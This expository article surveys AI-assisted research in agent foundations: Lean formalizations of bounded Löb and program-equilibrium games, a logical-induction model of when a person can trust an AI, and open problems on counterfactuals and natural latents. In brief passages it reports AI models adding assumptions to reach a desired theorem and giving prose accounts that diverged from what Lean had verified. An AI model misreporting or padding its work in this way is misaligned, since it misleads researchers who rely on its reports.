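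Duclaux and colleagues proved that this answer is wrong for large k. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if DIMCID defects, the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is automatically true for any opponent. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. A few more lines turn it into a proof of the statement DIMCID searches for, so DIMCID finds that proof and defects. "DIMCID defects" is therefore true if it is provable, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it is provable. So for large k, DIMCID defects against every program, just like DefectBot.

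Shortly after the exercise, Critch and colleagues used this kind of argument to prove that DIMCID defects against itself, but they apparently didn't notice that it works for any opponent. They also listed the game between DupocBot and DIMCID as an open problem. The correction settles that problem by showing that both defect.

### Proving that a search fails

Duclaux and colleagues studied the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs and determined the outcome for 69. The outcomes of the other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its length limit, that some search fails.

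One of the nine is the game between DupocBot and CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CupodBot, and it searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. DupocBot is not CupodBot, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate too if it can prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which requires proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

A proof of how such a program behaves can be longer than any proof the program searches for. AntiBot, for example, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved a false statement. Since the system proves only true statements, AntiBot finds no such proof and defects. Any proof that AntiBot defects must therefore be longer than k symbols.

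In the game with CupodTrollBot, DupocBot has to prove that a false statement has no short proof. This is about as hard as proving that the proof system is consistent up to length k, meaning that no proof of up to about k symbols leads to a contradiction. The system can prove this for any given k by checking every proof up to that length, but writing out the checks would take far too many symbols. Logicians know that the shortest proof needs at least k^ε symbols for some ε > 0, which could be far less than k. Nobody knows whether about k symbols are enough. If DupocBot's proof fits within its limit, both programs cooperate, and the system also has a short proof of its own consistency up to about length k. Otherwise, DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates.

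Critch and colleagues had also asked whether PrudentBot has a version with limited proofs. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one, but whether two copies of it cooperate or defect against each other depends on the same question about proof length. The original PrudentBot avoids this problem by using a stronger system for its second test, one that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Duclaux and colleagues stated in Lean what follows from each possible answer instead of assuming one as an axiom. They then checked how much the choice affects their conclusions about cooperation. They simulated 1,000 populations of eight programs, in which programs that score well become more common. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation if the undecided searches failed, and 959 did if the searches succeeded. In further experiments, where programs received only partial information about their opponents, more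 information generally led to more cooperation.

### Formalizing programs with unlimited proofs

In 2026 A. M. Berns released a Lean library for agent foundations. Its ModalAgents component formalizes the kind of program that Barasz and colleagues studied, with no limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues call it the closest earlier work to their own.

Without a limit on proof search, the mathematics is much simpler. One can describe each program by a formula in provability logic, where □ means "it is provable that". FairBot's formula, for example, is □Q, where Q is the statement that the opponent cooperates. A finite calculation then gives the outcome of any game between programs of this type. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues had a computer program that does this calculation fast enough to run tournaments. However, these agents have unlimited time to search for proofs, so no computer could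 run them. Duclaux and colleagues had to keep track of proof lengths, which accounts for most of the difficulty in their project and for all nine undecided games.

AI has also helped on a small scale with unlimited proofs. In an online forum discussion, *Is there only one FairBot?*, a participant used Claude to investigate whether FairBot is the only unexploitable program of its type that cooperates with itself. FairBot is the only one among programs whose formulas don't put one box inside another. But a program with the formula □□Q, which cooperates if it is provable that Q is provable, is also unexploitable and cooperates with itself. The two programs aren't equivalent, because PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against the other one.

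### What did the AI agents do?

The formalization by Duclaux and colleagues has about 159,000 lines of Lean and about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. It took about two months, and the researchers recorded changes to the code on 23 days. They designed the definitions, statements and overall architecture, and AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable models wrote most of the Lean. The code contains no `sorry` and adds no axioms to Lean's usual three. It builds on *Foundation*, a Lean library of mathematical logic that already included Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The researchers list ten definitions on which all the results depend, so a reader who trusts Lean and *Foundation* can concentrate on checking those.

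About 96,000 of the lines support a single step. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on the fact that if a statement has a proof, the system can prove that it has one by checking the proof line by line. When proofs are limited in length, we also need to know how long this check is. In 2016, Critch argued in one paragraph that its length should be roughly proportional to that of the original proof. Critch and colleagues then assumed this in 2022.

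Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, in which the length of the check grows no faster than the sixteenth power of the length of the proof. This is enough because the argument only has to check proofs that are extremely short compared with k. The code for this step changed on only five days. A small team would probably not have written 96,000 lines by hand to justify something that specialists already found plausible, so the agents may have made the most difference here.

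It isn't clear whether a person or a model came up with the key argument, which exchanges the two actions, or with the argument about DIMCID. The paper's statement on AI use lists models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the statement, the researchers used AI to give feedback on their methods, check mathematical arguments, write code and edit the text, among other things, but not to "propose or refine hypotheses", interpret the experiments or set the direction of the research. The statement doesn't specify where either argument came from, and an idea for a proof isn't obviously a hypothesis.

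Some evidence suggests that the idea was mostly human. Critch and colleagues had already published the symmetry argument and explained its flaw. The remaining task was to find a proof system in which the argument works, and Duclaux and colleagues write that they designed the definitions themselves. If so, the hardest creative step in settling the open problem was choosing a definition, since the proof on paper then takes only a few paragraphs.

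The paper also doesn't report how many prompts the researchers wrote, how many hours they spent supervising the agents, or what the computing cost, so we can't compare the effort with Ilin's 50 hours on the plasma theorem or tell how often the agents failed. But the project did find an error in a paper by specialists, in an exercise so simple that they gave the answer in a footnote without a proof.

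## What happened when AI did the mathematics of trust between idealized reasoners?

The programs in open-source game theory act only on what they can prove, but people who consult an AI often have to decide whether to rely on its opinion about something nobody has proved. In 2026 Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, and Anson Berns, who also released the Lean library that contains ModalAgents, worked on a mathematical model of this decision. Claude did much of the mathematics. The model combines logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can form opinions about mathematics, with a theory from philosophy about when to defer to an expert.

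### A market in mathematical statements

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe a reasoner that revises its probabilities for mathematical statements every day, while a slow process of deduction adds theorems to a list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner should give theorems high probabilities long before they appear on the list.

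A probability of 70% corresponds to a price of 70 cents for a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner has to buy and sell at its own prices. A trader is a program that takes the day and the price history as input and outputs how many shares of each statement to buy or sell. Its running time can grow from day to day, but on day n it must stay below some fixed polynomial in n.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit.

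A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is on the list of theorems, but neither A nor B is provable. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. At least one of the two statements is true, so together the shares are worth at least $10.

Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation in general by valuing a trader's cash and shares each day under every assignment of truth values still consistent with that day's list. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

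Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. The algorithm simulates traders, limits their budgets, and combines them into a single trader that would exploit the market if any efficient trader could. On day n it searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements are true. The combined trader therefore gains at most $1 in total, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

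Such prices exist only because a trader's orders must change gradually with the price. Consider the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and its shares are too cheap. Otherwise, it is false and they are too expensive. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. A trader whose orders change gradually must neither buy nor sell at some price, and the algorithm can use that price. With one such sentence for each day, a logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents.

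Logical inductors can learn patterns in theorems well before the theorems are proved. If a program can quickly write out a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its shortest proof is far too long to have been found by then. The same happens with statements that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length, even if that length grows extremely fast with n. The nine games that Duclaux and colleagues left undecided depend on short proofs of similar statements, but a logical inductor can become confident of such statements without a proof.

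Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on. Its guarantees apply in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor.

### Trusting a later self

A logical inductor also has well-behaved opinions about its own future prices. Roughly speaking, for a statement φ and a threshold p,

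P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ allows an error that shrinks to zero over time. If the inductor learned that its later probability for φ would be above 95%, its probability now would be at least about 95%, even if it currently considers φ unlikely.

Taken literally, the formula fails for the sentence "tomorrow's price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". If tomorrow's price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so its probability given that price should be 0. The exact theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one, so cases where the later price is barely above p count only partly.

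This theorem is about one reasoner at two different times. Demski and Berns needed a more general criterion to say when a person should trust an AI, because the person and the AI are different reasoners.

### When to let an expert decide

They took it from *Deference Done Better*, a 2021 paper by the philosophers Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues. In that paper, you defer to an expert if, whatever decision you face, you would rather base it on the expert's probabilities than on your own. The philosophers compare this to giving the expert power of attorney. They assume the expert wants what you want, so you and the expert can differ only in your beliefs.

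They proved that this preference is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust. Let X be any quantity whose value you don't know, such as the profit from an investment. You totally trust the expert if, for every X and every number t,

E_you(X | E_expert(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

In words, if you learned only that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate would be at least t too.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI and gives a small numerical example. Imagine that it concerns a piece of software that you think has a 50% chance of being safe. The AI's probability for "safe" is 80% if the software is safe and 10% if it isn't. You have to bet on "safe" or "unsafe", winning 1 point if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. If you choose for yourself, you expect 0 points. The AI would bet on "safe"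 exactly when the software is safe, so if you delegate, you expect 1 point.

Total Trust requires more than success in one bet, but it is easy to check here. Let X be worth x if the software is safe and y if it isn't. The AI's estimate of X is 0.8x + 0.2y if the software is safe and 0.1x + 0.9y if it isn't.

- If only the first estimate reaches t, it is the larger of the two, so x is greater than y. The estimate is an average of x and y, so x is at least t. Since you now know that the software is safe, your estimate is x.
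- If only the second estimate reaches t, the same argument shows that y is at least t.
- If both reach t, you learn nothing about the software, and your estimate is 0.5x + 0.5y. This equals 4/7 of the AI's first estimate plus 3/7 of its second, so it is also at least t.

You can trust an AI in this sense without copying its opinions. Suppose releasing the software gains 1 point if it is safe and loses 5 if it isn't, while holding it back gains nothing. Even if the software is safe, the AI would give that a probability of only 80% and hold it back, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 is negative. If you heard that the AI's probability was 80%, you would know that the software is safe and want to release it. But if you have to choose in advance between delegating and deciding without the AI's opinion, you lose nothing by delegating, because you would have held the software back too.

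Now suppose the AI's probability for "safe" is 20% if the software is safe and 80% if it isn't. The AI would lose the original bet every time. Dorst and colleagues show that you can count as deferring to such an "anti-expert" under a popular earlier account of deference. They designed their criterion to rule this out.

### How the criterion changed

Kevin Dorst had proposed a simpler condition that involved only probabilities, including conditional ones, and not estimates of other quantities. He conjectured that it was equivalent to preferring the expert's decisions. Two of his later coauthors, Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, developed computational methods for studying such models and found a counterexample.

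It has three possible worlds, to which you assign probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. The expert's opinions meet Dorst's earlier condition. A gamble pays 29 points in the first world and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The expert's estimate of its value is 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6 points, depending on the world, so the expert always accepts it. But your own estimate is

0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26,

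so you would rather decline. Total Trust correctly excludes this expert, whose estimate is always at least 0.3 while yours is negative.

Years before Demski and Berns began, a counterexample found with the help of computer methods had forced a change in the definition they would use. People could tell that the earlier definition had failed because they had decided what it was for.

Herrmann and colleagues, including Levinstein from the earlier paper, extended the theory to an AI whose values may differ from yours. Under some technical assumptions, letting the AI make every decision in a sufficiently varied range requires almost perfect alignment. If you would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants, the AI must prefer it too. For a narrower range of decisions, an AI's better knowledge can make up for some difference in values, much as people use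 financial advisers despite not wanting to pay their fees.

### From experts to logical inductors

These models have finitely many possible worlds, and everyone reasons about them perfectly. A mathematical theorem is true in every world, so everyone already gives it a probability of 100%. The models therefore can't describe a person who asks an AI whether a conjecture is true, or one who expects to understand a moral question better after thinking about it longer.

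Logical inductors can be uncertain about such questions and improve with time. In *What comes with cheap math?*, Demski (2026) explains that the project uses them to model both human scientific and philosophical progress and AI improvement. One can then ask when the human inductor is justified in trusting the AI inductor. Roughly, Total Trust would mean that if the human inductor learned that the AI inductor's estimate of a quantity was at least t, the human inductor's own estimate would be at least about t.

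Demski hopes the answers will help explain when recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, goes well or badly. He also wants to know how people who are unsure about moral questions should give an AI feedback on them.

Demski translated the results of Dorst and colleagues into the language of logical induction. He and Berns then investigated whether specific proposals for constructing an AI met the resulting criterion. Demski concentrated on positive results and Berns on negative ones.

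The definition of Total Trust has to change in translation because it uses a sharp threshold, t. The sentence about tomorrow's price shows that a sharp threshold causes trouble even when an inductor is judging its own later self. The choice of replacement affects what "trustworthy" means.

### Two months with Claude

Demski calls this way of working "vibe research", after "vibe coding", in which people describe the program they want and let an AI write it. The collaboration grew out of his online office hours, which Berns had started attending. They talked once a week and otherwise exchanged their raw AI chats and AI-written summaries of them. Demski could use the raw chats to have an AI write a different summary about whatever interested him most. They mainly used Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and occasionally asked GPT-5.5 for a second opinion.

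Demski asked Claude to verify everything in Lean. When he described the project, two months into working this way, he had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the Lean theorem statements. Instead, he read the proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and asked Claude how the Lean work had gone and whether the code formalized what the prose claimed. Several times this revealed big gaps between the claims and what Lean had verified, and he expected there were more.

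He doesn't describe the gaps individually, so it is hard to tell how serious they were. The gaps do show that questioning a model about its own formalization can expose errors that the kernel cannot detect. But the model may misread the Lean code when it answers, and nobody knows how many gaps the questions missed.

Reading the statements and definitions would have been a more direct check, and is usually much quicker than reading the proofs. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), in which AI agents also found the proofs and wrote the Lean, the author personally checked the main formal definitions and statements. Demski's approach is safe enough for a proof he has fully understood in prose, since he then doesn't need Lean to know that it is correct. It is riskier for results he hasn't worked through, because there the Lean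 code is the main evidence and he doesn't know exactly what it states.

Demski could not "confidently say that this was faster" than working without AI. He focused more on intuitions than on the mathematics, and he found it hard to guess how long similar results would have taken him alone. But he felt that Claude Opus 4.8 had passed a tipping point and that he could now just keep making progress. He was sure Anthropic's newer Claude Fable would have done better.

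By then he had spent a couple of weeks going more slowly and trying to understand everything himself. He wanted to know whether the Lean code matched the written explanations, whether the explanations matched the ideas he had been trying to express, and whether those ideas matched reality. He calls the backlog "intellectual debt", by analogy with technical debt, the work programmers leave for later when they take shortcuts.

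He also published a folder of chats, summaries and recorded meetings so that other people could continue the research, and warned that it probably contained some "AI slop". He asked contributors to share full transcripts, not only summaries. The comments under his post mostly discuss AI tools and the idea of doing science with them, not the mathematics of trust.

### Problems that Lean can't detect

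Demski lists several ways the model falls short even if all its theorems are correct. One is that its decision theory is naive. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed one. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The reasoners in the model take both boxes, so they will probably get only $1,000. The model also leaves out updatelessness, the idea that an agent should follow the policy that would have looked best before it received any information.

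Another problem is self-fulfilling prophecies. If an AI predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The prediction would be accurate, but believing it would have done harm. A theory that rewards accurate estimates needs some way to deal with predictions that change the outcome.

The model also covers only outer alignment, which means giving an AI the right objective. Training may still produce a system that pursues a different objective, as with the agent in the coin game.

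Herrmann and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework is limited by its assumption that the person and the AI both maximize expected utility, whereas real neural networks may have inconsistent preferences or behave differently in different contexts. They argue that the theory is still useful as a standard for rational delegation, and that if broad delegation is hard to justify even with such orderly agents, it will be harder with opaque ones. This is a reasonable defence of their negative results, but it is much less help to anyone who wants to show that a real system is trustworthy.

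### What does impressive mathematics tell a reader now?

Lean would not report an error for any of these problems. Demski concludes more broadly that people should now be less impressed by mathematics. An elaborate mathematical model used to be some evidence that the economist who published it had thought hard about the subject, even if the model was wrong, but AI can now produce the mathematics without that thought.

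Suppose, for illustration, that without AI, half of careful researchers could produce an impressive model of some subject, but only one in twenty careless ones could. Seeing such a model would make the odds that its author was careful ten times higher. If AI now lets half of the careless researchers produce one too, seeing it no longer changes those odds.

Demski accepts that mathematics keeps some of its rigor. But it is easy to get the desired theorem by adding assumptions, as Claude did in Ilin's plasma project, and Lean can't check whether a model describes the world well. He also thinks AI makes it easier for researchers to fool themselves, because it tries to do whatever they ask.

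Demski connects this to Herbert Simon's 1971 argument that information uses up people's attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Demski thinks AI is now making attention abundant too, and that the next scarce resource will be something like care, taste or discernment.

The economist Joshua Gans reached a similar conclusion after a year of trying to do research with AI as fast as possible. In *Reflections on Vibe Researching* (2026), he writes that he finished weaker ideas than before because he no longer reached the points where he would normally have dropped them. The AI also made subtle mistakes, for example about what each player in a game knows, and presented its formal results so confidently that he was tempted to believe them. He published some of the papers but, according to *more on vibe researching* (2026), still considered the experiment a failure.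 He plans to keep using AI, with deliberate pauses and more feedback from colleagues.

Two researchers' impressions are limited evidence, and Gans's experience doesn't show what would have happened if he had checked his work with Lean. Lean might have caught some of the claims that were too general, but it couldn't have shown him which ideas to drop.

Some mathematicians want more formal verification. In the *Zulip Chat Archive*, a record of discussions among Lean users, one participant describes a proposal to require it for AI-generated mathematics, to keep out proofs that sound correct but aren't. This would work well for a proof of a known conjecture, where readers mostly want to know whether the proof is valid. But the theorems in Demski's project are supposed to help people decide when to trust an AI, and a valid proof based on a bad definition of trust could mislead them.

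One commenter on Demski's post suggested that readers should now judge a result by the care behind it rather than by how impressive it looks. Readers can do this by reading the published transcripts. Demski chose to write out the results in his own words, as someone might paraphrase an argument to check that they understand it. He expected a rough draft to take at least another couple of weeks, and no finished version seems to have appeared since.

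## Are the questions of agent foundations formal enough for AI provers?

Some questions in agent foundations are ready for an AI prover, because someone has written down the exact statement and only the proof is missing. Other questions have an exact setting, but researchers still need to find the quantity that a theorem should be about. The hardest questions are about what a word such as "would" ought to mean, and answering them means finding a good definition.

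### The cost of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem turns a proof of "if P is provable, then P" into a proof of P. The first open problem in Levine's survey is to determine how much longer the second proof has to be. The proof system and the way of encoding proofs as numbers are fixed. If the first proof has k symbols and P has |P| symbols, the problem is to find the smallest F(k, |P|) such that P always has a proof of at most F(k, |P|) symbols.

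In the usual proof, the number of symbols needed to construct the self-referential sentence L depends on P but not on k. But the system must also check its own proof of L, which contains the original k symbols, and the length of that check could grow quickly with k. For a proof of 1,000 symbols, ignoring constants, Critch estimates that the check would take about a thousand symbols, but the bound that Duclaux and colleagues proved allows up to 10⁴⁸.

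An AI prover could start on this problem straight away. A more efficient construction would lower the upper bound, and a proof that no construction does better would give a lower bound. Levine writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn Löb's argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". A related question is whether the search limit two programs need to cooperate grows polynomially with the length of their descriptions. People still have to choose the proof system and the encoding. These choices may affect the answer, but logicians have standard options for both.

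### What does an agent believe?

Levine's second problem builds on the theorem by Richens and Everitt about reconstructing an agent's causal model from its choices. Suppose treatment A can cure only patients with a certain hidden condition, and treatment B can cure only patients without it. An agent must choose one treatment and wants to cure as many patients as possible. The experimenters control α, the fraction of patients with the condition, and tell the agent its value.

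Let a be the cure rate the agent expects from A among patients with the condition, and b the rate it expects from B among the others. Overall, A would cure a fraction αa of the patients and B would cure (1 − α)b. The best policy is to switch from B to A when these fractions are equal, at α = b/(a + b). If the agent switches at α = 40%, then b/a = 2/3, so the agent expects B to work two-thirds as well on patients without the condition as A does on patients with it. Other experiments give more equations, which together determine the causal model except in special cases such as exact ties.

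The theorem assumes that the experimenters know the exact probability of each choice, but in practice they see one choice at a time. Levine asks how many experiments they would need to recover the model to within an error η, if the agent's policy is never more than δ worse than the best one.

This is not yet a provable statement. Suppose a is 90%, b is 60%, and δ is 1.5 percentage points. Near the switching point the two treatments are almost equally good, so the agent may choose either one whenever α is between 39% and 41%. Even at 42% it may choose the worse treatment half the time. If the agent happened to switch at 41%, unlimited experiments would still give a ratio of 0.69 instead of 0.67. If both cure rates were half as high, the range where the agent can choose freely would be twice as wide.

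A good theorem therefore has to allow for an error that more data can't remove and include some measure of how much the agent's choices matter. In this example that measure is a + b. A system with many variables will need a more general measure, and finding it is part of the problem. Levine suggests starting with two variables, where one can calculate exactly which models fit the agent's behaviour.

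Richens, Everitt and Abel found a suitable quantity for a related problem about agents that pursue goals in several steps. If an agent can handle chains of n sub-goals, one can recover each probability in its model with an error of about 1/√n, even if the agent usually fails. The error halves if the agent can handle chains four times as long.

AI can sometimes find the missing formula. In a February roundup, Anthropic (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro simplified a set of expressions from theoretical physics, spotted a pattern in the first few cases and conjectured a formula for every n. Another version of GPT-5.2 derived the same formula and proved it after about 12 hours. People had chosen the problem and set up the framework but had not found the formula. They could also check the formula against known equations, whereas a bound on the number of experiments might be correct and still use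 an unhelpful measure.

### What would have happened otherwise?

In Newcomb's problem, an open box holds $1,000, and a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will take just that box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box win $990,000 on average and people who take both win $11,000, which suggests taking only the closed box. But the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty when the player chooses. If the chance that it is full is p, taking only the closed box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, which suggests taking both.

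Both calculations are correct, and Lean would accept either. The first treats your choice as evidence about what is in the box, and the second holds the contents of the box fixed. They use different meanings of "if I took both boxes."

The meaning is even less clear if the agent is a program and the predictor has run a copy of it. A program's output is a mathematical fact, like the value of 2 + 2, so asking what would have happened if the program had chosen differently is a bit like asking what the world would be like if 2 + 2 were 5.

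Expressing "would" with the "if … then" of logic fails even in a trivial decision. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of the sentence S: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." It takes the $5 if it finds a proof, and the $10 otherwise.

Surprisingly, such a proof exists. Suppose S is provable. Then the program takes the $5 and gets $5. Since it doesn't take the $10, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is automatically true. So if S is provable, S is true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves S, and the program takes the $5. For the same reason, the program DIMCID defects against a program that always cooperates.

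Functional decision theory is meant to avoid this by having the agent imagine a different output everywhere its algorithm runs, including inside the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, the agent then takes one box and probably wins $1 million. But the theory needs a rule for what counts as running the same algorithm. A copy of the program in another programming language presumably counts, but it is less clear whether a rough simulation does, or a person who thinks along similar lines. The theory also needs a rule for which other mathematical facts to change along with the output. Nobody has found a generally accepted definition. Critch put "Defining logical control" first in *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), a list for mathematicians with "a taste for theory-building".

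Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, raises another question of definition. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. Once you have seen tails, paying just costs you $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it sticks to the policy that looked best before the toss.

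If we replace the coin with the question of whether the millionth digit of pi is even, an agent that can calculate the digit may never have been uncertain about it. To apply the theory, someone has to decide how much mathematics the agent should set aside when it chooses its policy. One possible answer is to use a logical inductor's prices from an earlier day, but then someone has to choose the day.

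An AI prover can't start on these questions because there is not yet a statement to prove. Philosophers still disagree even about test cases such as Newcomb's problem, where the choice is between taking one box or two, although Demski counts it as a weakness of his model of trust that its reasoners take both.

### Proofs in the search for definitions

Better provers could speed up agent foundations even if much of the work is choosing definitions. Vanessa Kosoy made this argument in 2024, just after AlphaProof won its olympiad silver medal. She develops infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose environment may be too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. She accepted that much of the field is a search for the right formalizations, but she called obtaining proofs "a critical arc in the loop" and thought that good AI provers might decide whether the field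 succeeds.

A researcher typically proposes a definition and tries to prove that it has the properties it ought to have. If the proof fails, the researcher learns something about what is wrong with the definition and changes it. If each attempt takes months, one person can try only a few definitions a year. A fast prover would let them try many more.

A critic objected that research on AI provers would also improve AI reasoning in general and so bring dangerous systems closer. Kosoy replied that a responsible project could keep its methods secret, though she didn't count Google's parent company as responsible. The critic also pointed out that Google DeepMind had tested a system that reasoned in ordinary prose alongside AlphaProof. This second point turned out to be more important, because many of the best provers are now general-purpose models, so agent foundations researchers can use them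 without anyone building a special prover for the field.

Kosoy doubted that AI could come up with research ideas, but thought it could help with literature reviews. She also expected the benefits of better provers to grow only until proof search stopped being the bottleneck.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell study what must be true for two minds to share a concept, and they have tried to use AI throughout this research. The question matters for safety because people can't easily check what an AI believes, or tell it what they want, if its concepts have no counterpart in theirs.

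*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable, or latent, but their latents may differ. The question is when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses.

The answer uses two conditions. The first, mediation, means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know the variable. For example, successive rolls of a loaded die are independent once you know how it is loaded. The second, redundancy, means that you can work out the variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. For example, you can work out the colour of a bicycle in a photograph from any small patch of the bicycle.

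A natural latent satisfies both conditions. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is a natural latent. You can work it out from either region, and once you know it, the motion of the molecules in one region gives you no further information about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. Fixing the value of Bob's variable makes X₁ and X₂ independent. You can still calculate Alice's variable from either X₁ or X₂, and the two results always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so for each value of Bob's variable, Alice's has only one possible value.

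Natural latents are also the only variables with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know X₁. If every variable Bob could choose must determine Alice's, then X₁ must determine Alice's. The same argument works for X₂, so Alice's variable must satisfy redundancy.

This second result shows a good way to justify a definition. Wentworth and Lorell decided what a shareable concept should do, then proved that their definition guarantees it and that no weaker definition would. Nobody has a comparably clear requirement for a definition of "what would have happened". The theorem still assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and in many systems no natural latent exists.

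### A proof that fell apart

Exact natural latents are rare in practice, so Wentworth and Lorell mostly study approximate ones, using two versions of approximate redundancy. For a deterministic natural latent, X₁ and X₂ must each almost completely determine the latent on their own. For a stochastic natural latent, it is enough that X₂ adds almost no information about the latent once you know X₁, and vice versa.

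A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post by the same two researchers, suggested an example. The temperature affects whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose these two signs nearly always appear together. Once you have looked at the mirror, checking your skin adds almost no information about the temperature. You still don't know the exact temperature, so the temperature is only a stochastic latent. But whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror is a deterministic latent, because you can infer it almost with certainty from either sign.

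Stochastic latents are relatively easy to find in data, but the translation theorem needs deterministic ones. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that if a stochastic latent with small errors exists, so does a deterministic latent whose errors are larger by at most a constant factor. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof, and in August they published their own proof. In October Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that one of its steps was false.

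At one point Wentworth and Lorell thought the flaw was more than 80% likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory. They began to wonder whether they were measuring errors in the right way. In one night, a language model helped them prove a partial replacement for the false step, which Lorell said slightly raised his estimate of how useful such models were to him. On 31 October he proved a version of the whole step by measuring errors with Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of Kullback–Leibler divergence. But he wanted a better reason for choosing that measure than that it made the proof work.

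In this example of Kosoy's loop, a failed proof led the researchers to reconsider a definition, and people made the discovery that started the process.

### From search engine to prover

In early 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable, Wentworth gave a discouraging account of AI in this research. Lorell was trying to give language models tasks at least once a day. The models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combined a few such facts into a conceptually simple but technically dense proof. They also wrote useful code. For anything novel, they were "almost always useless" and wrote sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense.

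Wentworth later added that Claude Code had sped up their programming dramatically, although its taste was mediocre. When someone asked whether Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol were any better at novel work, the reply was that it was too early to say, but that the new models were definitely better at what earlier ones could already do fairly well.

Then, on 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a Lean proof of the conjecture about stochastic and deterministic latents. He had spent about a month trying different ways to use frontier models for writing Lean statements and proofs. The theorem concerns observables X and Y with finitely many possible values. It states that there is a constant C such that, for any latent Λ, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

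I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)].

Here H(Γ|X) is the average uncertainty about Γ that remains once you know X, and I(X;Y|Γ) is how much learning X would still reduce your average uncertainty about Y once you know Γ. The left side is the sum of the deterministic latent's errors, and the bracket is the sum of the stochastic latent's errors.

Lorell's proof gave C = 1771. The failed proof had given 9, and numerical experiments suggested that about 1.84 would be enough. Other people soon joined in. Claude Fable reduced the constant to 698, and a later contribution reduced it to 96. A separate Lean proof showed that C must be at least 1.948, so the experimental estimate was slightly too low. Another participant, working mainly with GPT-5.6, proved a version for any number of observables.

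The early 2026 verdict is out of date for proofs. It is hard to say how much of the change came from better models and how much from Lorell's way of using them. Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable to prove the same thing and another week asking it to formalize the result, but gave up after the model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times.

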